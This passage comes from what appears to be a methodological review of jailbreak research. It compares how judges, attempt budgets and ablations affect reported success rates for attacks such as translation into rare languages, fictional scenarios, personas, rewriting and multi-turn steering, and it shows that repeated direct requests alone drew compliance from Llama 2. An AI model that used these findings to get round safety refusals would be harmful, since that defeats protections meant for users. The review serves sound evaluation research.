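*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under changing rules instead of trying to match published figures. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and scored the replies with three judges. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had the highest average success rate of the eight with a keyword judge (96.0%) and the lowest with a language model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

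A ranking also reversed when the number of allowed attempts changed. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, while one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one reply per request. With at most five replies each, their rates were 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

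Nguyen and colleagues' most damaging result for causal claims came from a test without any attack. Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 direct requests when each was tried once, as judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. After 100 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 50% of them, or about 42% according to an informal check by hand. None of the eight attacks exceeded 30% on this model under the same judge, though none drew more than 25 replies per request. Like Chouldechova and colleagues' test of repeated direct requests, this result shows why the baseline needs as many attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

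### Eight explanations and the designs behind them

The table below compares the explanations in eight papers with the experimental evidence for them. All eight papers date from 2025 or 2026 and appear in earlier sections, which favored studies with instructive strengths or flaws, so the share of supported claims among them can't be generalized to the literature as a whole.

| Paper | Explanation | Comparison behind it | Does the design support it? |
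|---|---|---|---|
| Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas | One component contributes most to the attack | Components removed one at a time, or reworded neutrally | Yes, on the three models tested |
| Kim and colleagues | Length matters more than content in many-shot attacks | Harmful examples swapped for harmless ones or filler | Mostly, on Llama models, though the opening instruction also matters |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Persona, scenario and suffix reinforce each other | All eight combinations | Yes for whole passages, unless many uncertain labels are wrong |
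| Meincke and colleagues | Persuasion raises compliance | Prompts matched for length and tone, one pair per principle | Yes for the seven principles together, but not for each one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Message writing explains most of the variation between attacks | Modules swapped under equal budgets on one model | Only for the alternatives they tried |
| *AutoAdv* | Gradual steering and feedback make five turns better than one | Five turns against a single attempt | No, since extra attempts could explain much of the gap |
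| Song and colleagues | Multi-turn prompts beat single-turn ones | Prompts from two different systems, only one of them screened for success | No, since the writers and the screening also differed |
| Singhania and colleagues | An early refusal makes later success harder | Conversations sorted by the model's first reply | No, since harder requests draw more refusals |

The three unsupported explanations all concern conversations, where changing the number or outcome of turns tends to change other things too. Most of the better-supported explanations come from studies that mainly set out to find what makes a jailbreak succeed.

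BreakFun, the attack from Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, is an exception, because the paper presents a new attack and also tests its parts. It calls the main component the "strongest contributing factor". The design has clear strengths and some gaps:

| Check | What the paper did |
|---|---|
| Direct-request baseline | Not among the conditions of the ablation |
| Neutral replacement | Yes, for the wording of the main component |
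| Test of interactions | No, since each condition removes or changes one part |
| Equal budgets | Same requests, judge and deterministic settings as a rival attack |
| Repeated runs | Same results on 10 of 13 models, with a standard deviation of at most 2 points on the rest |
| Uncertainty intervals | None for the main success rates |
| Judge checks by arm | Three people labeled every reply, but the agreement figures pool the arms |
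| Dated model versions | The main list of models gives names without dates |

Removing the main component lowered the average success rate by 59 points, compared with 22 and 8 points for the other two. That ordering strongly supports the claim for these three models, all open-weight and run locally. The full attack was less effective on the commercial systems, where each component's contribution may also differ.

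The paper also calls the components "synergistic", which is a claim about interactions. If the components strengthened each other, the three drops would usually add up to more than the full prompt's gain over the direct request. The drops total 89 points. The full prompt succeeded 94% of the time, so its gain is 94 points if the direct request never works and 74 points if it works 20% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the direct request works, so a reader can't make even this rough check. A proper test would need prompts that combine the components in different ways.

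Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas also suggest a mechanism, that a complex technical task leads a model to follow a prompt's structure and overlook its harmful meaning. In a separate test, safety judges detected more of the attack prompts when a model first wrote out the readable text without the surrounding structure. This result fits the proposed mechanism, but as they acknowledge, the judges were different models doing a different task. It doesn't show what happens inside a model that answers the prompt.

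The missing dates also have practical consequences. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas left Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model on which BreakFun had its lowest success rate (25%), out of their comparison with the rival attack because the provider had already withdrawn that model.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another attack paper, checks its judge in more detail, comparing two judges separately for 31 combinations of attack and model. For one kind of attack, switching judges lowered the result by 10 points on one model and raised it by 10 on another, but the paper's conclusion that two components work better together held with either judge. The check doesn't cover the arm with paraphrased prompts. The paper also warns that the HarmBench evaluation software scores a reply as safe if the call to the judge fails. An outage during the arm that tests a component would therefore make that component appear to reduce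 success.

### When showing a vulnerability is enough

Researchers who publish attacks can reply that they never set out to explain why the attacks work. A successful jailbreak reveals a problem the developer needs to fix, whichever part of the prompt was responsible. Thorough experiments can also require a lot of computation. With its usual settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request, and an ablation that repeats the search for every component multiplies that number.

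One successful attempt is enough to show that a model *can* be made to give a harmful answer, provided that a person has checked the reply against the original request and the paper identifies the model version. To call the prompt a jailbreak, the paper also needs to show that the model normally refuses the direct request, preferably over several attempts.

The defense doesn't cover claims about how often the attack works or whether it beats another attack, since both depend on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts allowed. It also doesn't cover explanations of why the attack works, or advice to developers that relies on those explanations. For example, a paper that recommends training models to resist personas needs evidence that the persona helped the attack succeed.

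Attack papers often move from reporting success rates to explaining them within a few sentences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reprints a 2023 paper on PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes prompts to jailbreak another. The paper reports success rates between 50% and 88% on several models. It then states that the prompts also work on other models, which is "largely attributable to the human-interpretable nature of its attacks". The success rates could be accurate even if this explanation is wrong. Testing the explanation would require readable and unreadable prompts that are otherwise alike. Comparing PAIR with GCG would not be enough, because the two attacks also find their prompts in different ways.

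Researchers can also support an explanation by examining errors, as Lipton and Steinhardt recommend. They call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies, which took little effort, and learned why the translation attack scored so well with the keyword judge. Lipton and Steinhardt also praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique for training neural networks, for confining its speculation about why the technique works to a section labeled "Motivation". Authors who lack the resources to test their explanation of a jailbreak could do the same.
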